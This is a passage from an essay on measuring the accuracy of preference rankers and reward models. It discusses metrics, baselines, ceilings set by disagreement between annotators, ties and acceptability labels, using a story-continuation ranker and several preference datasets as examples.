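This model has the same form as the softmax used to train the ranker. For the storytelling result, it gives $\lambda \approx 2.73$, which implies a pairwise accuracy of about 73%, or 71% with nine options. Switching from one reasonable model to another changes the estimated accuracy by six percentage points.

*RMGAP* provides a rough check on both models, because it tested its best scalar ranker on the same responses in groups of four and in pairs. The ranker scored 49.2% on groups of four, from which the normal model predicts about 72% on pairs and Luce's model about 74%. It actually scored 70.0% on pairs, so both predictions were too high, though the normal model's was closer. For the storytelling ranker, a reasonable guess is an accuracy on pairs in the mid-sixties.

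The converted figure is close to the 68% accuracy of the generative ranker trained on screenwriters' choices, but the two rankers may not be equally good, because the datasets use pairs that differ in how hard they are to tell apart. The converted figure measures accuracy on pairs made up of a worker's favourite out of ten and a random one of the other nine.

### Near misses and margins

Top-1 accuracy records only whether the ranker put the annotator's choice first. In the alley example, the line about adrenaline came a very close second. If the annotator had chosen it, the ranking would still count as a miss, just as if they had chosen the line about the stone shard.

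Mean rank captures near misses. It is the average position of the annotator's choice in the ranker's order, so with ten candidates it is 1 for a perfect ranker and 5.5 for guessing. A guesser that always puts the distractor last would get 5. Mean rank also gives the pairwise accuracy exactly, with no assumption about normal distributions. If there are no ties,

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{N - \text{mean rank}}{N - 1}$$

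A candidate in position $r$ ranks above $N - r$ of the other $N - 1$ candidates, so the developers could have measured the pairwise accuracy from their existing test results. Without the ranks, the 23.3% accuracy is compatible with very different rankers. If the worker's choice came second in every miss, the mean rank would be 1.8 and the pairwise accuracy 91%. If it came last in every miss, the mean rank would be 7.9 and the pairwise accuracy 23%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the estimate of 67% depends entirely on the normal model.

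Log loss, the training loss averaged over the test choices, also accounts for the size of the margins. A ranker that treats all ten candidates equally has a log loss of 2.30, and one that rules out the distractor and treats the other nine equally has a log loss of 2.20. Raising $e$ to the power of the log loss gives an effective number of options. For instance, a ranker with a log loss of 2.0 is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely candidates.

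Log loss heavily penalises misplaced confidence, which accuracy and mean rank ignore. Multiplying every raw score in the alley example by ten would leave the order and the ranker's pick unchanged, but its loss if the annotator chose the stone shard line would rise from 5.12 to about 36. The scaling doesn't affect best-of-N, but it matters if a developer uses the probabilities, for example to sample more candidates when the ranker's confidence is low. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, predictions were more accurate when the model's confidence was higher, so its margins carried information.

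Miller suggests another alternative to right-or-wrong scoring, in which the score is the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. The adrenaline line would then score 0.200 instead of 0. For a language model that answers by sampling, this removes the sampling noise, and in Miller's example it cuts the variance of the estimated score by two thirds. The storytelling ranker always picks its top candidate, so it has no such noise. Average probability is also a flawed measure of a ranker because, unlike with log loss, overstating the probability of the top candidate can raise the expected score.

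### Stronger baselines than guessing

Random guessing is a very weak baseline. *AlpacaEval*, a toolkit for comparing chatbots automatically, shows how different a result can look against stronger ones. It had four people compare pairs of answers to about 650 instructions, and measured how often various judges agreed with the majority. It compared each person's choices with the majority of the other three.

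| Judge | Agreement with the human majority |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% |
| Always picking the longer answer | 62.2% |
| One person | 65.7% |
| Best GPT-4 judge | 69.2% |

The best judge is 19 points more accurate than guessing, but only 7 points more accurate than a rule that ignores the content of the answers. These results are from the GPT-4 era, but the same comparison applies to the stronger judges available now.

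Always picking the longest candidate is an obvious baseline because it takes one line of code, but its accuracy depends on the data. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) found that picking the longer reply and other simple rules were only 51.8% to 52.9% accurate. Its main result came from a small classifier that reads a language model's internal values. The classifier beat the best-equipped simple rule, a regression on length and the size of those values, by 8.6 points, with an interval of 7.2 to 10.1. Reporting a ranker's margin over a баseline like this is better than reporting its margin over 50%.

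A more demanding test of what the human labels added is to compare the ranker with a baseline that picks the candidate with the highest probability under the generator, as Meena did. The log-probability needs to be divided by the number of tokens, because otherwise short sentences would nearly always win. This comparison would be especially useful for the storytelling ranker, which started from a language model trained in the same way as the generator. If likelihood alone matched the worker's choice 20% of the time, the 20,000 human choices would have added little.

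Likelihood might do worse than that. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, tested a related score, which measures how much more probable a reply becomes after a model has trained on human-written answers. The score distinguished human writing from the original model's replies almost perfectly. But it matched people's preferences only weakly, and among replies of similar length, agreement fell to chance or reversed.

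A second human reader is the most informative baseline and the most expensive. This person reads the same story and chooses from the same ten continuations, and the baseline is how often the two readers' choices match. A ranker at 23.3% would be doing about as well as a person could if second readers matched the first 25% of the time, but badly if they matched 60% of the time. In *AlpacaEval*, human judgments cost $300 per thousand, compared with $13.60 for the best GPT-4 judge and nothing for the length rule.

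The 2020 paper compares the ranker's accuracy only with random guessing, not with any of these three baselines. The developers later asked other workers whether each continuation was acceptable, but their answers don't show which one they would have chosen. The length and likelihood baselines would have needed no new human labels.

The difference in accuracy between a ranker and a baseline also needs its own standard error. Suppose the longest continuation had matched the worker's choice 20% of the time, 3.3 points less than the ranker. Treating the two accuracies as separate experiments gives a standard error of 1.84 points for the difference, and a 95% interval that includes zero. But both accuracies would come from the same 1,000 choices, and Miller recommends computing the difference on each choice and averaging. If the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error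 would fall to 1.30 points and the interval would run from about 0.7 to 5.9 points. These figures don't account for choices that come from the same story.

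## How disagreement between annotators limits accuracy

No ranker can reliably predict a choice on which people differ, which is why a second reader is such an informative baseline. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Mansoor, 2023) describes two comparisons between summaries. In one, the annotators split evenly, eleven to eleven, and in the other they all chose the same summary. A ranker predicting a random annotator's choice will be right half the time on the first pair, however good it is, but could be right every time on the second. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the accuracy ceiling would be 75%. The storytelling test set also has a ceiling, but it is unknown because only one person chose from each set of ten.

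### Why choices vary

Some of the variation comes from individual annotators being inconsistent. Researchers measure this by giving people the same item twice and computing their self-agreement. *Consistency is Key* (2023) notes that researchers in physiotherapy and speech pathology often report self-agreement, but that it is "extremely uncommon" in work on language processing. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) reports both self-agreement and agreement between annotators for 17 datasets. Self-agreement was higher in all but one, which contained many low-quality annotations. The gap between the two measures shows how much of the variation comes from differences between people.

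Haste adds more disagreement, because a worker facing ten continuations may take the first decent one. The distractor catches people who don't read at all, but not people who stop reading after the fourth line. If two annotators see the options in the same order and both favour the top of the list, they can also agree for reasons unrelated to the text. The storytelling ranker isn't given a candidate's position, so it can't use this habit to predict their choices. Shuffling the list for each annotator removes this false agreement, but the habit still adds noise.

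Other disagreements come from different readings of the task. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), an OpenAI study of Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Some of that increase may come from politeness, but the increase suggests that much of the original disagreement wasn't a fixed difference in taste.

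Annotators would probably still disagree about some comparisons however long they discussed them. In one example from the same study, seven workers compared two summaries of a post by someone anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. Four chose the summary that contained an inaccuracy, and three chose the one that was accurate but missed the gist. They may all have read carefully but cared about different things.

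### Knowing whose choice to predict

Annotators' inconsistency and haste reduce the maximum accuracy any ranker can reach, but their differences in taste reduce it only for a ranker that has no information about whose taste it is predicting.

Suppose half of all workers want the man in the alley to commit a robbery and half want him to be harmless. The ranker has to choose between one line of each kind, and each worker picks the line that suits their plan 80% of the time. A ranker that knows nothing about the worker can't do better than 50%, because the two groups cancel out. A ranker that knows the worker's plan can reach 80%. In general, if $p_i^{(u)}$ is the probability that worker $u$ chooses option $i$, then

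$$\max_i \; \mathbb{E}_u\big[p_i^{(u)}\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_u\Big[\max_i p_i^{(u)}\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_u$ is the average over workers. The left side is the ceiling for predicting a random worker, and the right side is the ceiling for a ranker that knows each worker perfectly.

The storytelling ranker had some information about the worker's preferences, because the story so far included the worker's own sentences and earlier picks. Someone who has written three jokes will probably pick a fourth, and a ranker can learn that without knowing anything else about the person.

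A second reader's agreement with the writer is a complicated baseline for the ranker because it depends on how the reader chooses. A reader trying to guess the writer's pick can use clues in the story about its writer, which a reader picking a personal favourite ignores. The ranker's task is closer to guessing, so the ranker could in principle match the writer more often than a reader picking a favourite.

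### The ceiling and the agreement rate

Take one story so far and its $N$ candidates, and let $p_i$ be the probability that an annotator chooses candidate $i$. A ranker that picks candidate $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, so its best possible accuracy is

$$M = \max_i p_i$$

Two annotators who choose independently both pick candidate $i$ with probability $p_i^2$, so their agreement rate is

$$A = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^2$$

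Researchers can estimate $A$ easily, because two annotators per set are enough. $M$ is harder to estimate, but $A$ puts limits on it:

$$A \;\le\; M \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{(N-1)(NA-1)}}{N}$$

The lower limit follows from replacing one factor in each square with the largest probability:

$$A = \sum_i p_i \, p_i \le \sum_i M p_i = M$$

The two are equal when all the options that anyone chooses are equally popular.

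For the upper limit, set the favourite aside. The other $N-1$ candidates share a probability of $1-M$, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they share it equally. Therefore

$$A \ge M^2 + \frac{(1-M)^2}{N-1}$$

Multiplying by $N-1$ and collecting terms gives $NM^2 - 2M + 1 - (N-1)A \le 0$. The larger root of this quadratic is the upper limit. Both limits also hold for averages over a whole test set, because the upper limit is a concave function of $A$.

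With ten candidates and an agreement rate of 20%, the ceiling on the ranker's accuracy is between 20% and 40%. It is 20% if annotators divide evenly among five candidates and never choose the other five. It is 40% if one candidate gets 40% of the choices and the other nine get 6.7% each.

If the ranker's ten scores in the alley example were the true choice probabilities, two readers would agree about 15% of the time ($A = 0.153$), and no ranker could match a reader's choice more than 20.4% of the time ($M = 0.204$). From the agreement rate alone, we could conclude only that this ceiling is between 15% and 32%.

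The upper limit is the same as a bound that Thomas Cover and Peter Hart published in 1967 for nearest-neighbour classification, which labels a new case by copying the label of the most similar known case. With unlimited data, the most similar case is practically identical to the new one, so its label is like a second annotator's answer. The method's error is then $1-A$, while the lowest possible error is $e = 1-M$. Cover and Hart's bound is

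$$1-A \;\le\; e\left(2 - \frac{N}{N-1}\,e\right)$$

The inequality above implies that copying one person's answer leads to at most twice as many errors as the best possible prediction.

### What 23.3% implies for the story writers

The ceiling can't be lower than an accuracy that a ranker has reached. If we ignore sampling error, $M$ is at least 0.233 for the storytelling data, so

$$A \ge 0.233^2 + \frac{0.767^2}{9} \approx 0.12$$

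Two workers with the same story and the same ten options would therefore agree at least 12% of the time. This minimum is very weak, since workers choosing at random would agree 10% of the time. If the distractor doesn't count as an option, the minimum is 12.8%, compared with 11.1% for random choices. Both minimums apply only to workers who share the original writer's history with the story. New readers, who have no plans for the plot, could agree less often.

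The table shows what the ranker's 23.3% accuracy would mean at different agreement rates. The last column gives the ranker's gain over guessing as a share of the largest possible gain, $(0.233-0.1)/(M-0.1)$.

| Agreement rate | Accuracy ceiling | Share of possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 23% to 31% | 63% to 100% |
| 20% | 23% to 40% | 44% to 100% |
| 25% | 25% to 47% | 36% to 89% |
| 30% | 30% to 52% | 31% to 67% |
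| 40% | 40% to 62% | 26% to 44% |

The ranker could be almost as good as possible, or it could be missing three quarters of what is predictable. The best available hint comes from choices among four options that Ziegler and colleagues collected. An author and a hired labeler agreed 38% of the time on summaries and 44% on a sentiment task, compared with 25% by chance. The same chance-corrected agreement with ten options would be 26% to 33%, which would put the ceiling on accuracy somewhere between 26% and 55%.

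This is a guess based on different tasks and better-supervised workers. Story writers have more freedom than people summarising a post, which should lower agreement, but ten random continuations may differ more in quality than four summaries, which should raise it. Having a second reader judge each of the 1,000 test choices would cost little and would measure the agreement rate to within about three percentage points. The margin would be somewhat wider after allowing for choices from the same story.

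### Why human agreement is not the ceiling

The inequality shows that a machine's maximum possible accuracy is at least as high as the agreement between annotators. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) reached the same conclusion through simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Researchers have often treated agreement as the limit itself. For example, the main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* is that agreement "approximates an upper bound" on a classifier's performance.

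Suppose that in every pair, 84% of annotators prefer the first summary. Two annotators agree when both are in the majority or both are in the minority, which happens about 73% of the time. A ranker that always picks the first summary matches an annotator's choice 84% of the time. It does better than a second annotator because it always sides with the majority, and a second annotator sometimes doesn't.

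A 73% agreement rate could also arise if annotators were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. The ceiling would then be 73%, because a ranker can't exceed 50% accuracy on the split pairs. So 73% agreement allows a ceiling anywhere from 73% to 84%.

Stiennon and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time in the main evaluations. For a more controlled comparison, the study used pairs of summaries written by the same 1.3-billion-parameter model:

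| Predictor of one labeler's choice | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Length of the summary | 54.4% |
| Smaller reward model (1.3 billion parameters) | 65.8% |
| Another labeler | 68.6% |
| Larger reward model (6.7 billion parameters) | 70.8% |
| Majority of several other labelers | 74.4% |

The larger reward model predicted a labeler's choices slightly better than another labeler did, although the difference is about the size of the standard errors. The majority vote of several labelers predicted those choices better than either, so the rate at which two labelers agree was clearly not the upper limit on accuracy.

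Agreement of 68.6% also puts the accuracy ceiling between 68.6% and 80.5%, and the majority's result raises the lower limit to 74.4%. If the differences between the sets of comparisons don't matter much, the larger reward model's 70.8% accuracy is therefore between about 68% and 85% of the possible gain over guessing. This range is much more informative than the accuracy alone, and estimating it requires only a few extra labels for each pair.

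Agreement also depends on which candidates are compared. When both summaries came from a model already trained on human preferences, labelers agreed only 60.4% of the time, and the larger reward model was 62.3% accurate. The summaries had probably become more alike in quality. A drop in accuracy after the generator improves may therefore reflect more disagreement between labelers rather than a worse ranker.

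The argument changes when a correct answer exists, because a classifier could then be more accurate than the people who labeled its test data. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats a classifier's accuracy against pooled human labels as a lower bound on its accuracy against the unknown truth. A preference has no correct answer apart from the annotator's choice, so that choice is what the ranker has to predict.

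### Professional designers and the TASTE ceilings

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of image preferences with several annotators for every comparison, and used the annotators' votes to calculate ceilings on accuracy. The figures for images don't carry over to stories, but the dataset has the repeated judgments that the storytelling data lack.

Ten professional designers, in two groups of five, judged images that four current image generators had made from the same request, such as a poster or a logo. They rated the images on nine criteria, including typography, colour harmony and overall preference, with 80 requests per criterion. For each request, a designer compared all six pairs of images, which gives 4,320 pairs with five votes each.

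The designers agreed slightly more than chance would predict on every criterion. They agreed most on whether the image showed the requested text correctly and least on colour harmony. Overall, their agreement was about as high as among people ranking sushi or films, and lower than among people judging photo-style images.

Nine existing systems agreed with the designers' majority vote on only 49.9% to 54.3% of pairs. The best of them was trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons of AI-generated images. A small network trained on the designers' own votes, using image and text features from an existing model, reached 61.1%.

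| Vote among five designers | Share of pairs | Share if all voted at random | Trained model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 6.3% | 65.3% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 31.3% | 60.0% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 62.5% | 60.2% |

Zhu and colleagues compare the 61.1% with a "leave-one-out" ceiling of 74.1%, which they describe as one designer's accuracy in predicting the majority of the other four. But their formula calculates the share of the five votes that went to the winner, so each designer's own vote counts toward the majority they are supposed to predict. By this formula, five designers who tossed coins would score 68.75% on average.

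If we leave out each designer's own vote and count a 2–2 tie as half right, the figure falls to about 60%, and random votes score 50%, as they should. The vote shares also imply that two designers agree on 57.6% of pairs. Accuracy at predicting a single designer's vote can therefore be at most 69.5%, so the published 74.1% is too high for that task.

The trained model's task was to predict the majority of all five votes, which is easier than predicting one person's vote because individual quirks partly cancel out. If the designers voted independently, a perfect predictor could match the majority up to 83% of the time. The paper therefore seems too strict in warning that any accuracy above 78% on this data is suspect.

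The paper's second ceiling on accuracy, 76.7%, assumes a ranker that is always right on 5–0 and 4–1 votes and guesses on 3–2 votes. But a 3–2 vote doesn't prove that designers in general are evenly divided, and the paper's model was right on 60.2% of these pairs.

The breakdown by vote is more useful than either ceiling. The model was wrong on more than a third of the pairs on which all five designers agreed. Disagreement doesn't explain those errors, so the model fails to capture something that designers can see. The overall accuracy of 61.1% doesn't reveal this, because a model that was nearly perfect on unanimous pairs and guessed on most of the others could have scored the same.

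Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy on this data alongside the breakdown by vote and both ceilings. This is good advice for any preference data if the ceiling matches the task.

The team also tested whether the designers belonged to factions with opposing tastes by looking for cycles, in which the majority prefers image A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random voting would produce a cycle for 21.1% of requests, but the rate for each of the nine criteria was between 6.2% and 15%. The team concluded that the designers share one weak order of preference and don't form factions.

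That conclusion is too strong, because if the five designers formed two factions, each with its own consistent order, the larger faction would win every vote and no cycles would appear. The test can detect some divisions among three or more factions, but not a split into two. Comparing individual designers gives better evidence, and it shows that one designer in each group disagreed with the others on most criteria.

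### Estimating a ceiling from a few annotators

With only a few annotators per item, the obvious estimate of the accuracy ceiling, the share of votes that the most popular option received, can be far too high. Suppose ten continuations are equally popular, so that the true ceiling is 10%, and three annotators each choose one. The continuation with the most votes gets at least a third of them, and on average 43%, because annotators sometimes choose the same one by chance.

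Splitting the annotators into two groups avoids this. One group's votes determine the prediction, and the other group's votes test it. In the example, this would give 10% on average, which is the correct value. When a real favourite exists, however, a small first group will often fail to identify it, so the split estimate is too low on average. The simple vote share is too high on average, so the ceiling lies between the two.

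*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) applied this kind of split to a large dataset of emotion labels with an average of 3.4 annotators per text. It defines the ceiling the same way as $M$ above. With seven emotion categories, the estimated ceiling ranged from 61% to 74%, depending on the statistical method.

The estimated share of one classifier's mistakes that were unavoidable ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the method. The higher figure would mean the classifier was better than the best possible one. Inoshita treats such a result as a warning, since it suggests that the ceiling estimate is too low, that test labels have leaked into training, or that the ceiling and the classifier refer to different tasks. The only conclusion consistent across all methods was that at least about 33% of the errors were unavoidable.

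Inoshita also tries to separate real ambiguity from careless labels by assuming that each annotator sometimes gives an answer unrelated to the text. Whether to separate them depends on the purpose. A ranker can't predict the careless labels in an existing test set, so they lower the highest accuracy it can reach there. A developer who wants to know how well a ranker could serve attentive readers should try to remove them.

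### Rankers trained on split votes

Ranker training usually reduces several votes to a single winner, so a 6–4 vote counts as much as a 10–0 vote. A developer can instead train on the vote share. With the Bradley-Terry loss, a 60% share trains the ranker to score the winner $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher than the loser, and a larger share trains it to widen that gap.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that a small gap can have two meanings. Perhaps everyone finds the two texts about equally good, or perhaps some people love one of them and others hate it. Their ranker outputs two numbers for each text, an average rating $r$ and a spread $s$, and predicts that people prefer text 1 to text 2 with probability

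$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

As with an ordinary ranker, preference data don't determine where zero is. They don't determine the scale either, because doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predictions unchanged.

Fang and colleagues estimate both the average and the spread of a text's ratings by using two extra labels, which record whether the text is above a low quality threshold and a high one. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, a text that passes the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time has an average rating of 1 and a spread of 1. If it passes the low one only 69% of the time and the high one still 50%, it has the same average but a spread of 2.

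The method did better than the alternatives on four datasets with divided votes, including in best-of-N selection. But the threshold labels came from other reward models or from language-model judges, so the learned spread may partly reflect those models' scores rather than how much people disagree.

The spread of readers' ratings matters more when they choose among ten options than between two. For example, ten continuations might all have an average rating of 0, with a spread of 3 for one divisive continuation and 1 for each of the others. The divisive one would win exactly half of its comparisons with each of the others, so a ranker trained on pairs would give all ten the same score. But it would be the favourite of about 31% of readers, compared with less than 8% for each of the others. The storytelling ranker learned from choices among ten, so it could learn to favour divisive continuations.

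It is debatable whether the ranker should pick a line that 31% of readers like best, because many other readers may like that line least. Top-1 accuracy rewards the ranker for picking it anyway.

Pooling different tastes can also produce preferences that no single set of scores can represent. Suppose a third of annotators rank three replies A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A ranker that predicted the majority choice for each pair would be right 67% of the time. A ranker that gives each reply one score must put the replies in a single order, so it gets at least one majority wrong and is right at most 56% of the time.

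*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that finer distinctions between replies can make this problem worse. If a ranker's features don't distinguish two replies, their conflicting comparisons with a third are merged. More detailed features lose less information but expose more cycles, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. In experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the fit was often best at an intermediate level of detail.

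Cycles limit a ranker's accuracy on pairs, but not its accuracy at picking the favourite from a fixed set, where the ceiling is always $M$. If each annotator's own preferences are consistent, the cycles disappear once the ranker is given the annotator's identity.

### Testing rankers on stated tastes

*RMGAP* tests whether rankers can use such knowledge. For each original request, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A model then wrote four new versions of the request, each making a different answer the right one. For example, one original request asks for a definition of armed robbery. A version that asks for a precise legal definition fits the short, formal answer, and a version about a safety workshop for teenagers fits the long, casual one.

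Because the request states the preference, disagreement between people should hardly affect accuracy, and the ceiling should be close to 100%. But the best of 24 rankers picked the right answer out of four only 49.3% of the time. Rankers were also sensitive to wording. The best scalar ranker put the four answers in the same order for all three phrasings of a request 58% of the time. A much larger language model that wrote out a full ranking was equally accurate but kept the same order only 16% of the time.

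Language models wrote both the requests and the answers, and people checked only a 20% sample, so some of the answers labeled as right may be debatable. But those are unlikely to account for half of the cases. The rankers' input included the information about taste, but they often failed to use it.

The storytelling ranker may also have learned little from the worker's sentences and earlier picks, even though its input included them. Its developers could check by comparing its accuracy on the first choice in each story with its accuracy on the tenth. A rise would suggest that the ranker was using the longer context, although some of the gain could come from information about the plot rather than about the worker. To separate the two, they could ask a new reader to choose at the same points and see whether accuracy rose only for predictions of the worker's choices.

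## When several continuations are equally good

A worker who likes two continuations equally still has to choose one, and the dataset records that choice in the same way as a strong preference. The same worker might have chosen the other on another day. Some labels are therefore close to random, but a ranker still counts as wrong whenever it disagrees with them.

Suppose that $k$ of the ten options are equally good and better than the rest, and that the worker picks one of the $k$ at random. A ranker that always picks one of them never shows a bad option, but it matches the worker with probability only $1/k$, the highest accuracy possible in this case. A faultless ranker would score 23.3% if every turn had about 4.3 equally good options, since $1/4.3 \approx 0.233$. The number of equally good options could also vary between turns. If half of the turns had three and the other half had eight,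 a faultless ranker would score 22.9%.

The 23.3% could also come from a ranker that often picks poor lines on turns with a clear favourite. To tell these cases apart, we need to know how many options were good and whether workers cared which of the good ones they got.

### Indifference and divided taste

Readers of the alley story might split evenly between the line about adrenaline and "I wish I knew what was going on" because they are all indifferent, or because half firmly prefer one line and half the other. The votes would be the same in both cases, but the ranker's choice matters only in the second, where half the readers get the line they like less.

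Asking the same person twice helps to distinguish indifference from a settled taste. An indifferent reader repeats the earlier choice about half the time, while a reader with a settled taste nearly always does. The second question should come after a delay, with the options reshuffled. Careless readers are inconsistent too, so a low repeat rate doesn't prove indifference.

A more direct method is to offer a "no difference" option. Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, lets them vote for a draw. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that 30–40% of the votes in three datasets from the site were draws. Draws were 37% more likely than usual on very easy queries and 35% more likely on highly objective ones, as rated by GPT-4.1. The gap between the two chatbots' overall ratings hardly affected how often users voted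 for a draw. The most subjective queries more often produced a winner, which Tang and colleagues suggest may be because creative tasks provoke stronger reactions. If the same is true of fiction, story writers may be indifferent less often than the $1/k$ argument assumes. But ten samples from one generator could be more alike than answers from two different chatbots, which would make indifference more common.

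The tie option needs careful wording, because people also choose it when both answers are bad. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) counts such votes as ties. Separate "both good" and "both bad" options would be more useful for a ranker, since only "both good" means either choice is fine.

People also disagree about which comparisons are ties. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared chatbots' answers to 80 two-part questions. On the first part, two people agreed 63% of the time when ties counted as a verdict, and 81% when the analysis left out every comparison with a tie vote. On the second part, the figures were 67% and 82%. Leaving out ties removed about a third of the comparisons.

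The published counts imply that when at least one of two people voted for a tie, both did in only about 27% of cases on the first part and 36% on the second, so the other person usually had a preference. The paper's best-known result, that GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, leaves out ties. With ties included, they agreed 66% of the time.

### The acceptability test

The storytelling workers could not choose "no difference", and nobody asked them the same question twice. But Nichols and colleagues asked other workers whether each continuation was acceptable, even if it was not the best. Three workers read the story so far and judged every continuation in a set, and the majority decided each continuation's label. Nichols and colleagues discarded the judgments of any worker who called a distractor acceptable.

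| System | Acceptable continuations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without story training | 305 of 900 | 33.9% |
| GPT-2 trained on stories | 358 of 900 | 39.8% |
| The ranker's picks from the story-trained model | 62 of 100 | 62% |

The rows for the two generators cover all nine continuations in 100 sets, so they show how often a random pick would be acceptable. The ranker raised the share of acceptable picks from 39.8% to 62%. With only 100 picks, the 95% interval is roughly 52% to 71%, but all of it is well above 39.8%. The benefit of story training is less certain. The generators differ by 5.9 points, and the interval for that difference just includes zero if judgments within a set have a correlation of 0.1.

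The ranker still picked an unacceptable line 38% of the time, usually from a set that contained an acceptable one. If each continuation had an independent 39.8% chance of being acceptable, 99% of sets would contain at least one acceptable line. On that assumption, the ranker closed about 38% of the gap between picking at random and picking an acceptable line whenever the set contains one. If unacceptable lines tend to occur in the same sets, fewer sets contain an acceptable line, and the ranker closed more of the gap.

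The labels are unreliable, since the three workers were unanimous only 41.9% of the time. If they had voted at random, each with a 40% chance of choosing "acceptable", they would have been unanimous 28% of the time. The 41.9% may also include the distractors, which the workers always rejected unanimously because the developers had discarded everyone who accepted one. If so, workers were unanimous on only about 35% of the real continuations.

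Careless judgments probably don't explain the ranker's advantage, though. If a share $e$ of the majority labels is wrong, independently of which line the ranker picked, the measured gap is $1-2e$ times the true one. If one label in five were wrong, the true rates would be about 33% for a random pick and 70% for the ranker, a gap of 37 points instead of the measured 22.

### Putting the two tests together

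At an acceptability rate of 39.8%, about 3.6 of the nine real continuations in a set were acceptable. This figure allows a rough test of whether the ranker learned any distinction finer than acceptable versus unacceptable.

Suppose that workers are indifferent among the acceptable lines and choose one at random. The ranker picks an acceptable line 62% of the time, and each time it has a 1 in 3.6 chance of being the worker's choice:

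$$0.62 \times \frac{1}{3.58} \approx 0.17$$

A ranker that always picked an acceptable line would match the worker 28% of the time. The real ranker matched the worker 23.3% of the time, more than the 17% expected from its acceptability rate. So when both picked acceptable lines, they seem to have picked the same one more often than chance would explain. The ranker may therefore have learned some finer preferences.

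It is only a hint, mainly because the number of acceptable lines, $k$, varies between turns. A match is much more likely on a turn with one acceptable line than on a turn with seven, and the average of $1/k$ is at least 1 divided by the average $k$. If each line is independently acceptable with probability 39.8%, the average of $1/k$ is about 0.34 instead of 0.28. The predicted match rate then rises to 21% if the ranker finds an acceptable line equally often regardless of how many there are, but only to 18% if, as seems more likely, it does worse when there are fewer.

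Larger variation in the number of acceptable lines per set could explain the whole result. Suppose about two thirds of the sets had one acceptable line and the rest had nine. The average would still be 3.6, but a ranker with a 62% acceptability rate would match the worker 33% of the time even if it chose at random among the acceptable lines. That example is extreme, but a level of variation between it and independence could produce 23.3%.

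Workers may also have picked lines that the three judges considered unacceptable. If they did so at random, the predicted match rate would fall below 17%, which would strengthen the hint. But it would also mean that the writer wasn't choosing from the judges' list of acceptable lines. A writer with a plan for the plot might seriously consider only two lines, and a ranker that scored those two equally and above the rest would match the writer's choice half the time.

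The developers could settle much of this with their existing labels. For each of the 100 sets, they know how many lines were acceptable ($k$), which line the ranker picked and which the writer picked. For the sets in which both picks were acceptable, they could compare the number of matches with the sum of $1/k$. With perhaps 50 such sets, the answer would be imprecise, but it would not depend on a guess about how $k$ varies.

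### People choosing the next line of a dialogue

Dialogue researchers had the same problem with next-utterance classification, in which a system reads a conversation and picks the line that came next from a list. The other options come from elsewhere in the dataset. Lowe, Serban and colleagues (2016), in *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification*, gave people this task with five options, so guessing would score 20%.

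| Who chose | Film dialogue | Twitter | Ubuntu technical support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers without Ubuntu expertise | 65.9% | 74.1% | 52.9% |
| Eight computer science students | 69.7% | 88.4% | 83.8% |
| A neural network | 50.6% | 66.9% | 66.2% |

For films and Twitter, the first row also includes ten workers who said they knew Ubuntu, an operating system.

Lowe and colleagues acknowledge that the false options may also be reasonable replies, and their results suggest that this happened often. The students' score on film dialogue rose from 69.7% to 94.0% when the correct response only had to be among their top two choices. So the students usually narrowed the list to two lines and then sometimes chose the wrong one. Film lines are often short and generic, which probably makes a random line more likely to fit. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only eight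 students.

The answer is much harder to predict in the storytelling task. A random line from another film often has nothing to do with the conversation, whereas the story generator wrote all nine real continuations for the same story. If people can't reliably pick out the true reply from random ones, we should expect top-1 accuracy far below 100% when all the options were written to fit the story.

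Scoring rules can allow for several good replies. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes two that David DeVault and colleagues developed after observing that judges chose the same utterance only about half the time. "Weak agreement" treats all adequate utterances as equally right, so it suits cases where judges are indifferent between them. "Voted appropriateness" weights each utterance by the judges' votes. This is better when the number of people who like an utterance matters, but it gives a ranker less than full credit for choosing one of several equally popular utterances.

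### Counting ties

Ties can occur in the ranker's scores as well as in people's judgments. A scalar ranker like the storytelling one almost never gives two texts the same score, but a language model asked to rate texts from 1 to 10 often does. *ReactionBench* (2026), a test of how well models predict people's reactions to videos, tried such ratings on 150 questions, and between 52% and 81% of the questions had a tie for the highest score.

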